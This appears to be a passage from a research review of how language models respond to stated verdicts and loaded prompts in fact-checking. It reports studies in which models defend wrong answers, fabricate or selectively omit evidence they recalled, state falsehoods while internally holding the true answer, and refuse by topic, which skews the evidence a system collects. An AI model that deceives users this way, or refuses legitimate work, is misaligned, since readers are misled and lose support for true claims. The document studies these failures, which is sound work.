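Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, told seven models to defend each wrong option in 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The models had to open by stating that the option was the correct answer, and could not use words such as "however" or "although". A model that could not make the case without hedging could reply with a fixed refusal code. Separately, the researchers asked each model every question in the normal way to check whether it knew the answer.

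| Model | Refused to defend a wrong option, when it knew the answer | Refused to defend a wrong option, when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 43.3% |

Models refused about as often whether or not they had knowledge of the answer. On average, they refused 13.5% of the time with that knowledge and 11.6% without it. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often, but slightly more without the knowledge than with it, so its refusals were no sign that it had detected an error.

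These rates probably overstate how often a model would defend a wrong verdict when given a normal fact-checking prompt. The instructions described any hedging as failure, and the refusal code was "I_AM_WEAK". The prompt also made it fairly clear that the task was to argue a case, whereas a fact-checking prompt presents the verdict as settled. But when an argument opens with "The correct answer is" and contains no "however", a reader can't tell from the text whether the model was mistaken, following instructions or playing a role.

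Nikeghbal and colleagues also showed the arguments to models that had answered correctly, and the models switched to the wrong answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model. The models that were hardest to mislead tended to write the most misleading arguments. For each question, the researchers identified the argument that had changed the most models' answers. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of these, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.7%. A more capable model may therefore be more dangerous when asked to explain a wrong verdict, unless it also objects more often, and GPT-5.1 almost never objected.

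A model may also give the right answer when tested directly but fail to retrieve it while following a different request. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for the true answer inside Minerva-7B while the model replied to prompts that asserted a falsehood. Minerva answered 29 of 125 such prompts wrongly, and in 25 of those 29 cases the researchers could read the true answer in the model's internal activity while it wrote the false one. This is a small study of one model, but it is evidence that a model can contain the true answer when it makes the error.

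### When models do object

Some models do reject a false premise reliably. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two chatbot replies. The next message congratulated the model on choosing the reply it had rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine of the fifteen accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 criticised a reply as "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred that reply, the model praised it as focused and clear.

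The models could usually check the false account against their own earlier message, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly worse, while six remained nearly perfect. An ordinary verdict-stating prompt is more like this harder version, because the model has written nothing earlier that could conflict with the verdict. Any supplied evidence could conflict with it, but the model has to work out for itself that the two disagree.

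Wu also told the models truthfully which reply they had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. In the thirteen models for which this test ran correctly, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. The same models could therefore reject a false statement about their choice but accept an opinion that it was wrong. This fits the earlier distinction between sycophancy and accommodation, and suggests that a low score on one does not reliably predict a low score on the other. However, Wu's models were judging the quality of replies rather than the truth of claims.

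### Asking why a true claim is false

No published experiment appears to have given ordinary instruction-tuned models many true claims, asked them to "explain why the claim is false", and counted how often they complied. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system, G-Defense, splits each claim into parts and has GPT-3.5 write two explanations for every part, one for why it is true and one for why it is false. When a part is simply true or false, one of the two prompts therefore asks for a defence of the wrong verdict.

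In one of the results they print, the true claim was that a newly discovered amphibian had been named *Dermophis donaldtrumpi* as an unflattering reference to the US president. Asked why it was false that a new species had this name, GPT-3.5 replied, without giving evidence, that "there is no newly discovered species of amphibian" called that. Asked why it was false that the name was an unflattering reference, it wrote that the name referred to the president's climate policy, which supports the claim more than it refutes it.

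Wang, Ma and colleagues found that explanations for the correct label scored higher for quality on average. They suggest that models struggle to write a convincing case for the wrong label without evidence to support it. If so, readers could recognise many wrong verdicts by their thin explanations. This may not hold for models newer than GPT-3.5, which Nikeghbal and colleagues found can write wrong arguments good enough to mislead other models. Quality scores also don't measure how often a model complies, because a flat denial like the one about the amphibian is a poor explanation that still complies fully.

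In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), a study outside fact-checking, software decided whether an odd sensor reading came from the industrial process, the instrument or the data connection, and small language models explained the decision. The software was right for 234 of 260 incidents (90%). None of the 1,300 explanations named a cause other than the one the software had chosen, so roughly 130 of them explained a wrong decision without proposing the right one. The prompt required the models to keep to the chosen cause, so this result follows from the design and does not measure the models' judgement. A fact-checking system that requires the explanation to match the label constrains the model in the same way.

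A stated label can also change an explanation without changing the decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries of a document, with labels showing which one came from a language model. They then swapped the labels without changing the summaries. To measure how much the labels alone changed a model's reasons, they looked only at cases where its preference stayed the same, and they report substantial rationalization of this kind. The labels gave a source rather than a verdict, but the same method would work on fact-checks.

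### What a fluent explanation is worth as evidence

LLaDA's result gives a measured rate to use in the earlier calculation of how much a reader can learn from a supporting explanation. Suppose the source of the verdicts is right 80% of the time, so that out of 1,000 verdicts, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Suppose also that the model supports every right verdict and, like LLaDA, defends 56% of the wrong ones. Readers will then see supporting explanations for 800 right verdicts and 112 wrong ones. A verdict with a supporting explanation therefore has an 800 in 912 chance of being right, or about 88%.

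If the model defends all 200 wrong verdicts, the chance stays at 80%. In general:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *r* / *w*

Here *r* is the share of right verdicts that the model supports, and *w* is the share of wrong verdicts that it supports. If the odds that a verdict is right start at 4 to 1, and *r* = 1 and *w* = 0.56, the model's support raises them to about 7 to 1. An explanation that leaves the odds unchanged may still be useful, for example by pointing to a document that the reader can check.

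The calculation assumes that the reader notices whether an explanation supports its verdict, but does not check the evidence or judge the quality of the argument. A reader who can judge quality may learn more, at least when the model chooses its own verdict. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, reports flawed explanations for 91.2% of wrong conclusions and 8.8% of right ones. If those rates are correct, an explanation without flaws would raise the chance that the verdict is right from 80% to about 98%. But the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so they may instead be the shares of flawed explanations that came with wrong and right conclusions. Most readers would also miss some of the flaws, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models could persuade people of false answers to science questions.

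Even the 88% is probably too high for a real system. The 56% comes from a model that wasn't told to defend the verdict, and most of the ordinary models described above complied more often when they were told to. The calculation also treats all wrong verdicts as equally easy to defend. In practice, editors and classifiers tend to catch the absurd errors, and the errors that remain are the ones a model can most easily defend.

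Finally, the calculation assumes that the reader would see any explanation that contradicted its verdict. Many systems would treat such an explanation as a fault and run the prompt again. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of defending a wrong verdict, a system that allowed three attempts would defend about 91% of its wrong verdicts. The reader's 88% would then fall to 81%, only one point above the 80% that the verdict had without an explanation.

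## Experiments that reword the request

The experiments with wrong verdicts mostly used one form of request and tested whether the model accepted the verdict. Other experiments keep the claim fixed and change the wording around it. If the reply changes while the claim and the evidence stay the same, the difference is a *framing effect*. The best of these experiments include both true and false claims, because a model that agrees with everything will be right about every true claim and wrong about every false one.

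### Five wordings of one claim

For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) assembled about 13,000 claims. Players of a game that encouraged tricky statements wrote 10,418 of them from Wikipedia articles. Another 1,945 are about health, and 693 are scientific claims written by experts. The researchers put every claim into five requests. For the false claim about the Sphinx, the requests were roughly these:

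| Level | Request (shortened) |
|---|---|
| 0, neutral question | Can you verify whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile? |
| 1, mild presupposition | It has come to my attention that the Sphinx is east of the Nile; can you tell me more? |
| 2, clear presupposition | It is widely accepted that the Sphinx is east of the Nile. Can you provide further evidence? |
| 3, writing request | I have found credible sources stating that the Sphinx is east of the Nile; could you help me write an article confirming this? |
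| 4, writing demand | Compile a report confirming that the Sphinx is east of the Nile. |

The requests contained no evidence, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers tested GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025 and January 2026. They ran each model both with extended reasoning before the reply and with little or none.

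That produced too many replies for people to read, so the researchers had GPT-OSS 20B, one of the tested models, judge whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or took neither side. To check the judge, three people labelled 400 replies, and at least two of them chose the same label for 397. The judge had an F1 score of 0.93 against those majority labels. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the judge's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. The judge was weakest on replies that took neither side, with an F1 of 0.80. A second judge from another model family mostly gave the same labels. All 400 replies were about Wikipedia claims and came from GPT-OSS and the larger Qwen, so nobody has checked how well the judge labels Gemini's replies about health.

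A reply counts as accurate if it agrees with a true claim, disagrees with a false one, or takes neither side on a claim that is partly right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning, accuracy on false claims fell from 82.9% with the neutral question to 45.3% with the writing demand. On true claims it rose from 80.4% to 94.1%.

### More agreement or worse discrimination

Those two changes could have the same cause. A model that becomes more agreeable will accept more true claims and more false ones, even if it can still tell them apart as well as before. Averaging the two accuracies separates these possibilities. Let *T* be the share of true claims that the model agrees with, and *F* the share of false claims that it agrees with. If every reply takes a side, accuracy on false claims is 1 − *F*, and the average is:

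(*T* + 1 − *F*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*T* − *F*) / 2

The average depends only on the gap between *T* and *F*. If a new wording raises the model's agreement with true claims and with false claims by 20 points each, neither the gap nor the average changes. The average falls only when the model gets worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones, and it is 50% for a model that guesses.

The two models below responded to the wordings very differently. The averages are calculated from the accuracies that Sathyanathan and colleagues report.

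| Level | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no reasoning: true claims | False claims | Average | Qwen 3 8B, with reasoning: true claims | False claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 82.9% | 81.7% | 57.5% | 80.0% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 77.7% | 81.1% | 66.5% | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 74.6% | 80.4% | 67.6% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 62.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% | 59.8% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 45.3% | 69.7% | 81.5% | 55.2% | 68.4% |

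Qwen became much more agreeable, but its average stayed close to 68.5%. Gemini's average hardly moved over the first three wordings, then fell by more than ten points when the user asked for a document, leaving it only slightly ahead of Qwen, a much smaller model.

Qwen's agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true after a demand than after a question, even though its average accuracy stays steady. The earlier formula for the value of a supporting explanation applies here if every reply that failed to disagree with a false claim counts as support for it. Suppose half the claims are true. A claim that Qwen supports then has a 74% chance of being true after a neutral question, but only 65% after a writing demand, because Qwen supports many more claims, both true and false, after the demand. For Gemini, the chance falls from 82% to 63%. Qwen's objections become more informative after the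 demand because it objects to fewer true claims. A claim that it disputes has a 65% chance of being false after the neutral question and a 75% chance after the demand.

Replies that take neither side make these scores harder to interpret, because they count as wrong whether the claim is true or false. If a new wording makes a model agree where it used to hedge, its score rises on true claims and stays the same on false ones, where agreeing is also wrong. Its average therefore rises even though it has become no better at telling true from false. Some of Qwen's stability could come from this.

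GPT-5 Mini shows the opposite effect. With minimal reasoning, its accuracy from level 2 to level 3 fell from 80.2% to 65.4% on true claims and from 63.2% to 51.3% on false claims. More agreement can't explain the drop on true claims, because agreeing with a true claim is correct. On 159 mixed claims, where only a non-committal reply is right, its accuracy rose from 17.6% to 48.4%, so it was probably avoiding a position much more often. At level 4 it went back to taking a position.

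### Presupposing a claim and asking for an article

Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) devised the five levels for *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*. The newer study took its health claims from their dataset, UPHILL. In October 2023 they put claims such as "vegetarians are unaffected by COVID" to the leading chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with 28% of the false claims when asked neutrally and 60% when told to write an article. The rate rose from 32% to 76% for InstructGPT, an older model, but only from 23% to 28% for Bing Copilot, which searched the web.

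Kaur and colleagues also made up 166 claims that the models were unlikely to have seen, for example that a liquid-only diet helps with depression. Most of their human raters found these claims absurd. When told to write in support of them, GPT-4 agreed with 84% and Copilot with 71%. Copilot's resistance to loaded wording therefore did not extend to claims that nobody had debunked.

In both studies, much of the increase in errors came from the request for a document. ChatGPT agreed with 26% of false health claims after a neutral question, 32% when the user cited a study, and 52% when the user also asked for help with a report. Gemini's accuracy on false claims fell by about 8 points over the first three wordings and by another 29 over the last two.

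Levels 3 and 4, where models performed worst, are the closest to a prompt that states a verdict, because both kinds of prompt ask for writing with a fixed conclusion. These levels arguably do not test a model's judgement, since one of the templates asks for an essay "in support of" a claim, and a model can write one without accepting the claim. This objection has some force for chatbot users in general, but less for fact-checking, where the publisher presents the result as a finding.

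The models often qualified their agreement. Kaur and colleagues read 100 replies in which ChatGPT had supported a false claim after a neutral question, and found that 89 of them qualified that support, often by mentioning early-stage research. GPT-4 qualified its support in 64 out of 100. These replies still count as agreement, though an attentive reader would be less convinced by them than the label suggests.

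One of the question templates meant to be neutral implies that the claim is true, because it begins "I'm interested in learning more about how" and then states the claim. This probably makes the measured effect of loaded wording slightly too small.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of claim. Averaged over the five wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning was right about 75.8% of the false Wikipedia claims, 69.0% of the false health claims and 48.6% of the false scientific claims. It was right about 92.6% of the true scientific claims. The model apparently treats specialist claims as plausible whether or not they are true, and a reader without the training to check them would probably have the same difficulty.

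### What reasoning changed

Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Its effect on how much a writing demand hurt was less consistent:

| Model | Average without reasoning, neutral question | Writing demand | Average with reasoning, neutral question | Writing demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 59.8% | 45.6% | 71.3% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 68.7% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 68.4% |
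| Qwen 3 32B | 71.9% | 66.7% | 72.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.9% | 67.5% | 73.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 69.7% | 82.2% | 75.1% |

These are again averages of the accuracies on true and false claims. GPT-5 Mini reasoned minimally in the columns headed "without reasoning", and GPT-OSS used its medium setting in the columns headed "with reasoning". Reasoning roughly halved the loss for Qwen 3 32B and reduced it for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12 points to 7. It made little difference to the loss for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS lost slightly more with reasoning than without, though they started from a higher level. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims when the user demanded a report. (GPT-OSS without reasoning scored below 50%, which is possible because non-committal replies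 count as wrong on both true and false claims.)

Reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more decisive. On mixed claims, it took neither side in 18.5% of replies without reasoning and in 5.0% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never took neither side in either setting. Many claims that fact-checkers label "half true" or "missing context" would count as mixed, so a model that reasons its way to a firm answer may do worse on them.

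To find out how reasoning goes wrong, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, 30 from each model at each of the four loaded levels. In 57% of cases the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning, and in most of those it made a small factual error while collecting support for the claim, then built on the error. In 43% it selected supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. It fabricated evidence in about 12%. The categories overlap, because a model can be uncertain and selective in the same reply.

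Almost all the fabrications occurred at levels 3 and 4, where the user demanded evidence in writing. Since those two levels made up half the sample, roughly a quarter of the failures there involved fabrication. Selective evidence was far more common overall, and it is harder for an editor to catch.

The researchers call some of this behaviour deceptive, and the reasoning does show models leaving out evidence they had just recalled. But the models had been asked to confirm a claim, and selecting evidence that supports it is a natural way to do that. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that this happens because models may treat agreement as what the user wants and because developers train them to converge on a single final answer. In mathematics, a wrong step often leads to a contradiction that the model can detect, but an argument built on a wrong date can reach its conclusion without one.

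### Stated and presupposed falsehoods

The five requests differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of presupposing a falsehood rather than asserting it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* tested this on Minerva-7B, the small model whose internal activity often contained the true answer. Minerva got 18 of 25 items wrong when the question presupposed a falsehood, but only 3 of 25 wrong when the prompt stated the same kind of falsehood as an explicit premise. Every prompt ended by asking for the fact in question, so the model had a chance to correct the error.

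If larger models behave the same way, they may be more likely to object to a verdict given on a separate line ("Verdict: False") than to the same verdict given within the request ("Explain why the claim is false"). This would be easy to test, but the evidence so far comes from 25 items and one model.

Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked direct versions of their loaded questions about German parties. GPT-4o answered these correctly 89.5% of the time when the answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. Mistral 7B scored 80.1% and 43.1%. Both models therefore leaned towards yes even when the question was not loaded. Llama 3 8B scored close to 50% whether the answer was yes or no, which suggests that it knew little about German party programmes.

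When asked loaded questions, Mistral accepted the false assumption in 64.1% of replies and rejected it in 10.4%. Llama accepted it in 31.3%, gave a vague reply in 48.1% and rejected it in only 20.7%. Llama also had less knowledge to begin with, so its lower acceptance rate doesn't show better judgement.

GPT-4o's false beliefs led it to agree much more reliably than its correct beliefs led it to object. When it had answered the matching direct questions wrongly almost every time, it accepted the false assumption in all three replies in 85% of cases. When it had consistently answered them correctly, it consistently rejected the assumption in 53% of cases. GPT-4o also objected to false statements about the far-right AfD more readily than its knowledge of the party would predict. Lachenmaier and colleagues think this may reflect how people talk about controversial parties rather than a political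 bias in the model. A fact-checker can't assume that a model will resist a wrong verdict equally on all subjects.

These results can't be averaged like those above because the researchers collected replies to questions with true presuppositions but did not analyse them, so a model that objected to every loaded question would have scored 100%.

### Rewordings that state no verdict

Prompts can also change a model's output without stating or presupposing a verdict, and such changes show how much noise rewording alone can cause.

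In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about situations from law, finance and medicine. In one, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to name in the suit. Legal experts had classed this as a question about courts. The researchers asked "Is this a courts question?", where the correct answer is yes, and "This is not a courts question, correct?", where it is no. They then asked the same about "consumer", a plausible but wrong category. With paraphrases and added reasons, each situation yielded about 63 yes-or-no questions.

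The models answered between 52.4% and 61.0% of these correctly. No model answered every question correctly for even one situation, so all nine scored 0.0% on what the paper calls *strict accuracy*. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models' answers depend on surface form and that lack of knowledge is not the problem.

That reading is too confident for the yes-or-no questions. Half of them have the answer "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 50%, and the models did little better. A question like "This is not a courts question, correct?" is also confusing to answer in one word, even for people. Strict accuracy is a harsh measure as well, because a model that got 95% of the questions right, with errors scattered at random, would answer all 63 correctly for only about 4% of situations. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so newer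 models might do much better.

The multiple-choice results are more informative. Naming one of the options in the question changed the answers of small models a great deal:

| Model | Accuracy when the question named the right option | When it named a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |

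Mistral and the smaller Llama largely followed the suggestion, while the larger Llama mostly ignored it. Kim and colleagues also tried a neutral question with a reason that pointed towards a wrong option. Accuracy then ranged from 67.4% to 85.2%, compared with 55% to 62% on the neutral question alone. The slanted reasons appear to do less harm than naming a wrong answer, but the test can't show that they are harmless. A truly misleading reason should not make a question easier, so these reasons probably helped in some other way.

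Serafeimidi's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, identified seven common strategies for fact-checking prompts. They include giving worked examples, casting the model as an expert fact-checker, asking for step-by-step reasoning and breaking the claim into parts. Serafeimidi tested six of the seven, leaving out debates between several models as too costly, and added two variants that ask for evidence on both sides. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B received the same claims and evidence with each of the eight templates and had to give a verdict and an explanation.

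On 350 numerical claims from PolitiFact, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 54.9% to 69.4% depending on the template. On 150 claims that required evidence from several Wikipedia pages, Llama's ranged from 38.0% to 63.3%. Worked examples gave the best result on this second set, and a template that required three arguments for the claim and three against before the verdict gave the worst. With so few claims, differences of three or four points mean little, but a gap of 25 points is too large to be chance. Changing only the prompt's style can therefore alter a small model's verdicts about as much as a writing demand altered Gemini's verdicts on false claims when reasoning was on.

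The explanations seemed to change much less. Serafeimidi had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation matched the evidence. For any one model and set of claims, the templates' average ratings differed by at most about 0.4 points. The shortest template, which showed the claim and evidence and asked "Thoughts?", got the highest rating in three of the four comparisons.

even though it gave no guidance on how to weigh the evidence.

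The list of permitted verdicts is also part of the wording. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) had Llama models check 17,856 PolitiFact claims with two, three or five possible labels. With web evidence, the best model got 73.4% right with two labels, 58.9% with three and 40.5% with five. Having more ways to be wrong explains only part of this drop, because the model also closed less of the gap between the paper's baseline and a perfect score: about 47% with two labels, 35% with three and 24% with five.

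Sahitaj and colleagues expected the explanations to get worse along with the verdicts, but they found no measurable difference. The program that scored the explanations had no reference answers. With five labels, about 60% of the explanations supported a wrong verdict, yet they scored about as well as explanations written with two labels. Such scores are therefore a poor way to detect that a stated verdict has misled a model.

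Even a small edit to a prompt can have a large effect. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, first asked models to back each statement with a short quotation from the source, then changed only that instruction to ask for a quotation that supports every point in the statement. The share of fully supported statements rose by an average of 11.3 points across 14 models. An experiment that compares a prompt stating a verdict with an open prompt needs to keep every other instruction identical, or it may measure the effect of a different change in wording.

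### Most of these prompts assume that the claim is true

Nearly all the loaded prompts in this section are worded as if a claim were true. For example, a model given "Compile a report confirming that the Sphinx is east of the Nile" is being told to support a false claim. In fact-checking, the model is more often told to reject a claim, as in "Explain why the claim is false", which is dangerous when the claim is true. The five-level study contains no prompt that tells the model to refute a true claim.

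Models may treat the assumption that a claim is false differently from the assumption that its negation is true, even though the two are logically equivalent. The *Framing QA* models had trouble with negated questions, and published fact-checks contain many more refutations than confirmations, so models have more examples of refutations to imitate. In the Delft experiments, GPT-4o-mini repeated a wrong "False" label for 47% to 73% of claims with most templates, but it usually repeated a wrong "True" label for no more than 24%.

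The word "false" may also change how an explanation sounds. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports that the emotional tone of models' output shifted dramatically when they were told a headline was false, but only slightly when they were told it was true. One suggested reason is that a headline already carries some journalistic authority, so "true" adds little and "false" is unexpected. Calling the text a "claim" instead of a headline might narrow the difference, because "claim" already invites doubt, but the study did not test this.

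Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, did push models in both directions. They added a hint to each question, either towards an answer or away from it, and compared how often the model gave that answer:

*S* = log₁₀ (share giving the answer when nudged towards it / share giving it when nudged away)

A score of 0 means the direction of the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. The hints ranged from tentative to certain and were phrased as statements, questions or commands. Commands had the most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout chose the better of two replies, a confident command scored 1.83, which means the model picked a reply about 68 times as often when nudged towards it. A confident question scored 0.02, which is practically no effect.

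Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 with a confident command. The formula includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, which caps the score at 6. Mistral must therefore have chosen the reply about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away from it. The Claude models were generally harder to influence, and on debate questions Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to go against confident hints.

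The result for commands is concerning because "Explain why the claim is false" is a command. However, Bhalla and Gligorić asked about matters of opinion, so the model had no right answer to stick to, and they allowed only a one-word reply. Their score also combines pushes towards "yes" and "no", so it can't show which has more effect.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) provides the closest evidence on true claims. In its experiments, simulated users expressed doubt about settled science on climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of the three models responded by presenting two equal sides, although Cheon had expected them to. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5 7B softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral 7B hardly reacted. Tests suggest that Mistral's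 internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt, in which case the model was not resisting it.

Llama was not this firm on every subject. When sceptical users repeated myths about vaccines, its rebuttals became slightly weaker. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the underlying facts less firmly.

A user who expresses doubt has not settled on a verdict, so the model can answer by restating the evidence. But if the user asks the model to explain why a true claim is false, restating the evidence means refusing the task. Cheon did not give the models such a request, so their resistance to doubt does not show that they would resist a wrong verdict.

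## Whether gathering evidence protects the result from a stated verdict

In most of the rewording experiments, the models had no sources to consult. Looking things up seemed to help in 2023, when the only chatbot with web search that Kaur and colleagues tested was the hardest to sway with loaded health questions. But a wrong verdict in the prompt can influence what a model searches for, and a model that finds the right documents can still misjudge them.

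Two studies of these risks seem to disagree. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, slanted the search in a fact-checking system and found its verdicts barely changed. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave models with research tools a false note that a reviewer had already settled the outcome. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a model had got right without it, even though the models had often collected decisive evidence against it.

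### A fact-checking system with a slanted search

Bakke and Heggelund worked with HerO, the most accurate of the seven systems compared in *ClaimCheck*. Yoon, Jung and colleagues described it in *HerO at AVeriTeC* (2024). It checks a claim in five steps:

1. A Llama model reads the claim and writes eight imaginary passages from a fact-check of it.
2. The system searches a store of sentences from web pages for words that appear in the claim and the passages, and keeps the best 10,000 matches.
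3. It converts the claim, the passages and the sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It keeps the ten sentences closest to the average of the claim and the eight passages.
4. A Llama model writes a question that each of the ten sentences answers.
5. Another Llama model reads the claim and the ten questions and answers, writes a short justification, and chooses one of AVeriTeC's four verdicts.

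The imaginary passages help because a fact-check uses words that the claim doesn't, such as "lawsuit" or "settlement". Yoon and colleagues scored the retrieved sentences by their similarity to the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had found, and the passages raised the score modestly, from 0.26 to 0.28. The system discards the passages after the third step, so facts invented in them cannot become evidence. Those facts can still affect the search, because the passages supply eight of the nine vectors in the average.

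HerO's normal prompt lets the model write a passage for any of the four verdicts. Bakke and Heggelund replaced it with three other prompts, one asking for passages that supported the claim, one for passages that refuted it, and one for passages that weighed both sides. They ran AVeriTeC's 500 development claims through the system with each prompt, always using the small Llama 3.1 8B and keeping 5,000 sentences in the second step.

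Llama made up material for whichever side it was asked to argue. When asked to support a claim that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, it cited a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson, but Isaacson's biography came out in 2011. Llama called the same story a popular myth when asked to refute it.

### What the slant changed

The slant changed which documents the system found. Bakke and Heggelund measured this with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of documents two lists share divided by the number of distinct documents across both. The lists from the supporting and refuting prompts had a similarity of 0.42, and those from the refuting and balanced prompts had a similarity of 0.56.

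Bakke and Heggelund take this to mean that about half of the documents were unique to each prompt, which overstates the difference. If two lists of ten share six documents, they contain fourteen different documents between them, and the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. With seven shared, it is 7/13, or 0.54. Any two prompts therefore shared about six or seven documents in ten. Some of the remaining difference is probably noise, because HerO writes its passages with some randomness, so even two runs with the same prompt would not retrieve identical lists. Bakke and Heggelund don't report how much such runs differ.

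The verdicts changed much less:

| Prompt for the passages | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerO's own | 28.4% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.518 |
| Support the claim | 32.4% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.480 |
| Refute the claim | 28.4% | 66.0% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.490 |
| Weigh both sides | 28.2% | 66.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.522 |

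The largest shift, 4 points, amounts to 20 claims out of 500. However, these are totals, so a claim that moved from "supported" to "refuted" cancels one that moved the other way. The last column suggests that this happened. The refuting prompt changed no verdict's share by more than 0.8 points, yet the score fell by 2.8. (The score counts a verdict as correct only if the evidence also resembles the annotators' evidence, so worse evidence could account for part of the fall.)

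Bakke and Heggelund trace one claim through all four versions, chosen because its verdicts differed. The claim was that the US politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud. The supporting prompt led to "conflicting evidence", HerO's own prompt to "not enough evidence", and the other two to the correct verdict, "refuted". All four versions also contained an error unrelated to the slant. In the fourth step, Llama wrote a question about "Matt Gaetz's company, VITAS", although the company had belonged to his father. A fact-checking system can therefore introduce a false presupposition of its own while gathering evidence.

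Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verdicts stayed so steady because the final model concentrates on a few key sentences, or because different documents had much the same content. When they gave Llama the 500 claims with no evidence, it chose "not enough evidence" for 235 and agreed with the full system on only 31.2%, so the final model was not simply repeating what it had memorized. Training may also have contributed. Yoon and colleagues trained HerO's verdict model on AVeriTeC, where most claims are refuted, and a model that strongly tends to answer "refuted" will look steady whatever evidence it gets.

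### Refusals on one side only

Llama refused at least once to write supporting passages for 94 of the 500 claims (18.8%), but it refused to write refuting passages for only 2 (0.4%).

The 2 refusals are the closest thing to a direct count of how often an ordinary model objects to arguing against true claims. If about a quarter of the claims were true, as in AVeriTeC's test set, Llama was asked to argue against more than 100 true claims and refused for at most 2 of them. The count is incomplete because Bakke and Heggelund searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss a passage that argued the opposite side without saying so. Even when asked to argue for the claims, most of which were false, Llama refused to write only 214 of 4,000 passages.

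The reason for the refusals is unclear. Bakke and Heggelund write in one place that Llama refuses to support claims it believes to be false, and in another that it refuses to support potentially harmful ones. Their examples fit both explanations. For instance, Llama replied that it could not assist when asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, which is both false and sensitive. Bakke and Heggelund do not report how many of the 94 claims were true. The refusals are useful warnings if Llama refuses because a claim is false, but if it refuses because of the topic, true claims about vaccines or presidents lose part of their supporting case.

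That loss could bias a system towards refuting claims. Suppose a system collects a case for each side before it decides, and the claim is true but touches a sensitive subject. The model writes all eight passages against the claim, and the system searches with them. To find evidence for the claim, the system searches with several copies of "I can't assist you with that request", which will retrieve little. The final judge then receives more evidence against the claim than for it, with nothing to show that refusals caused the imbalance.

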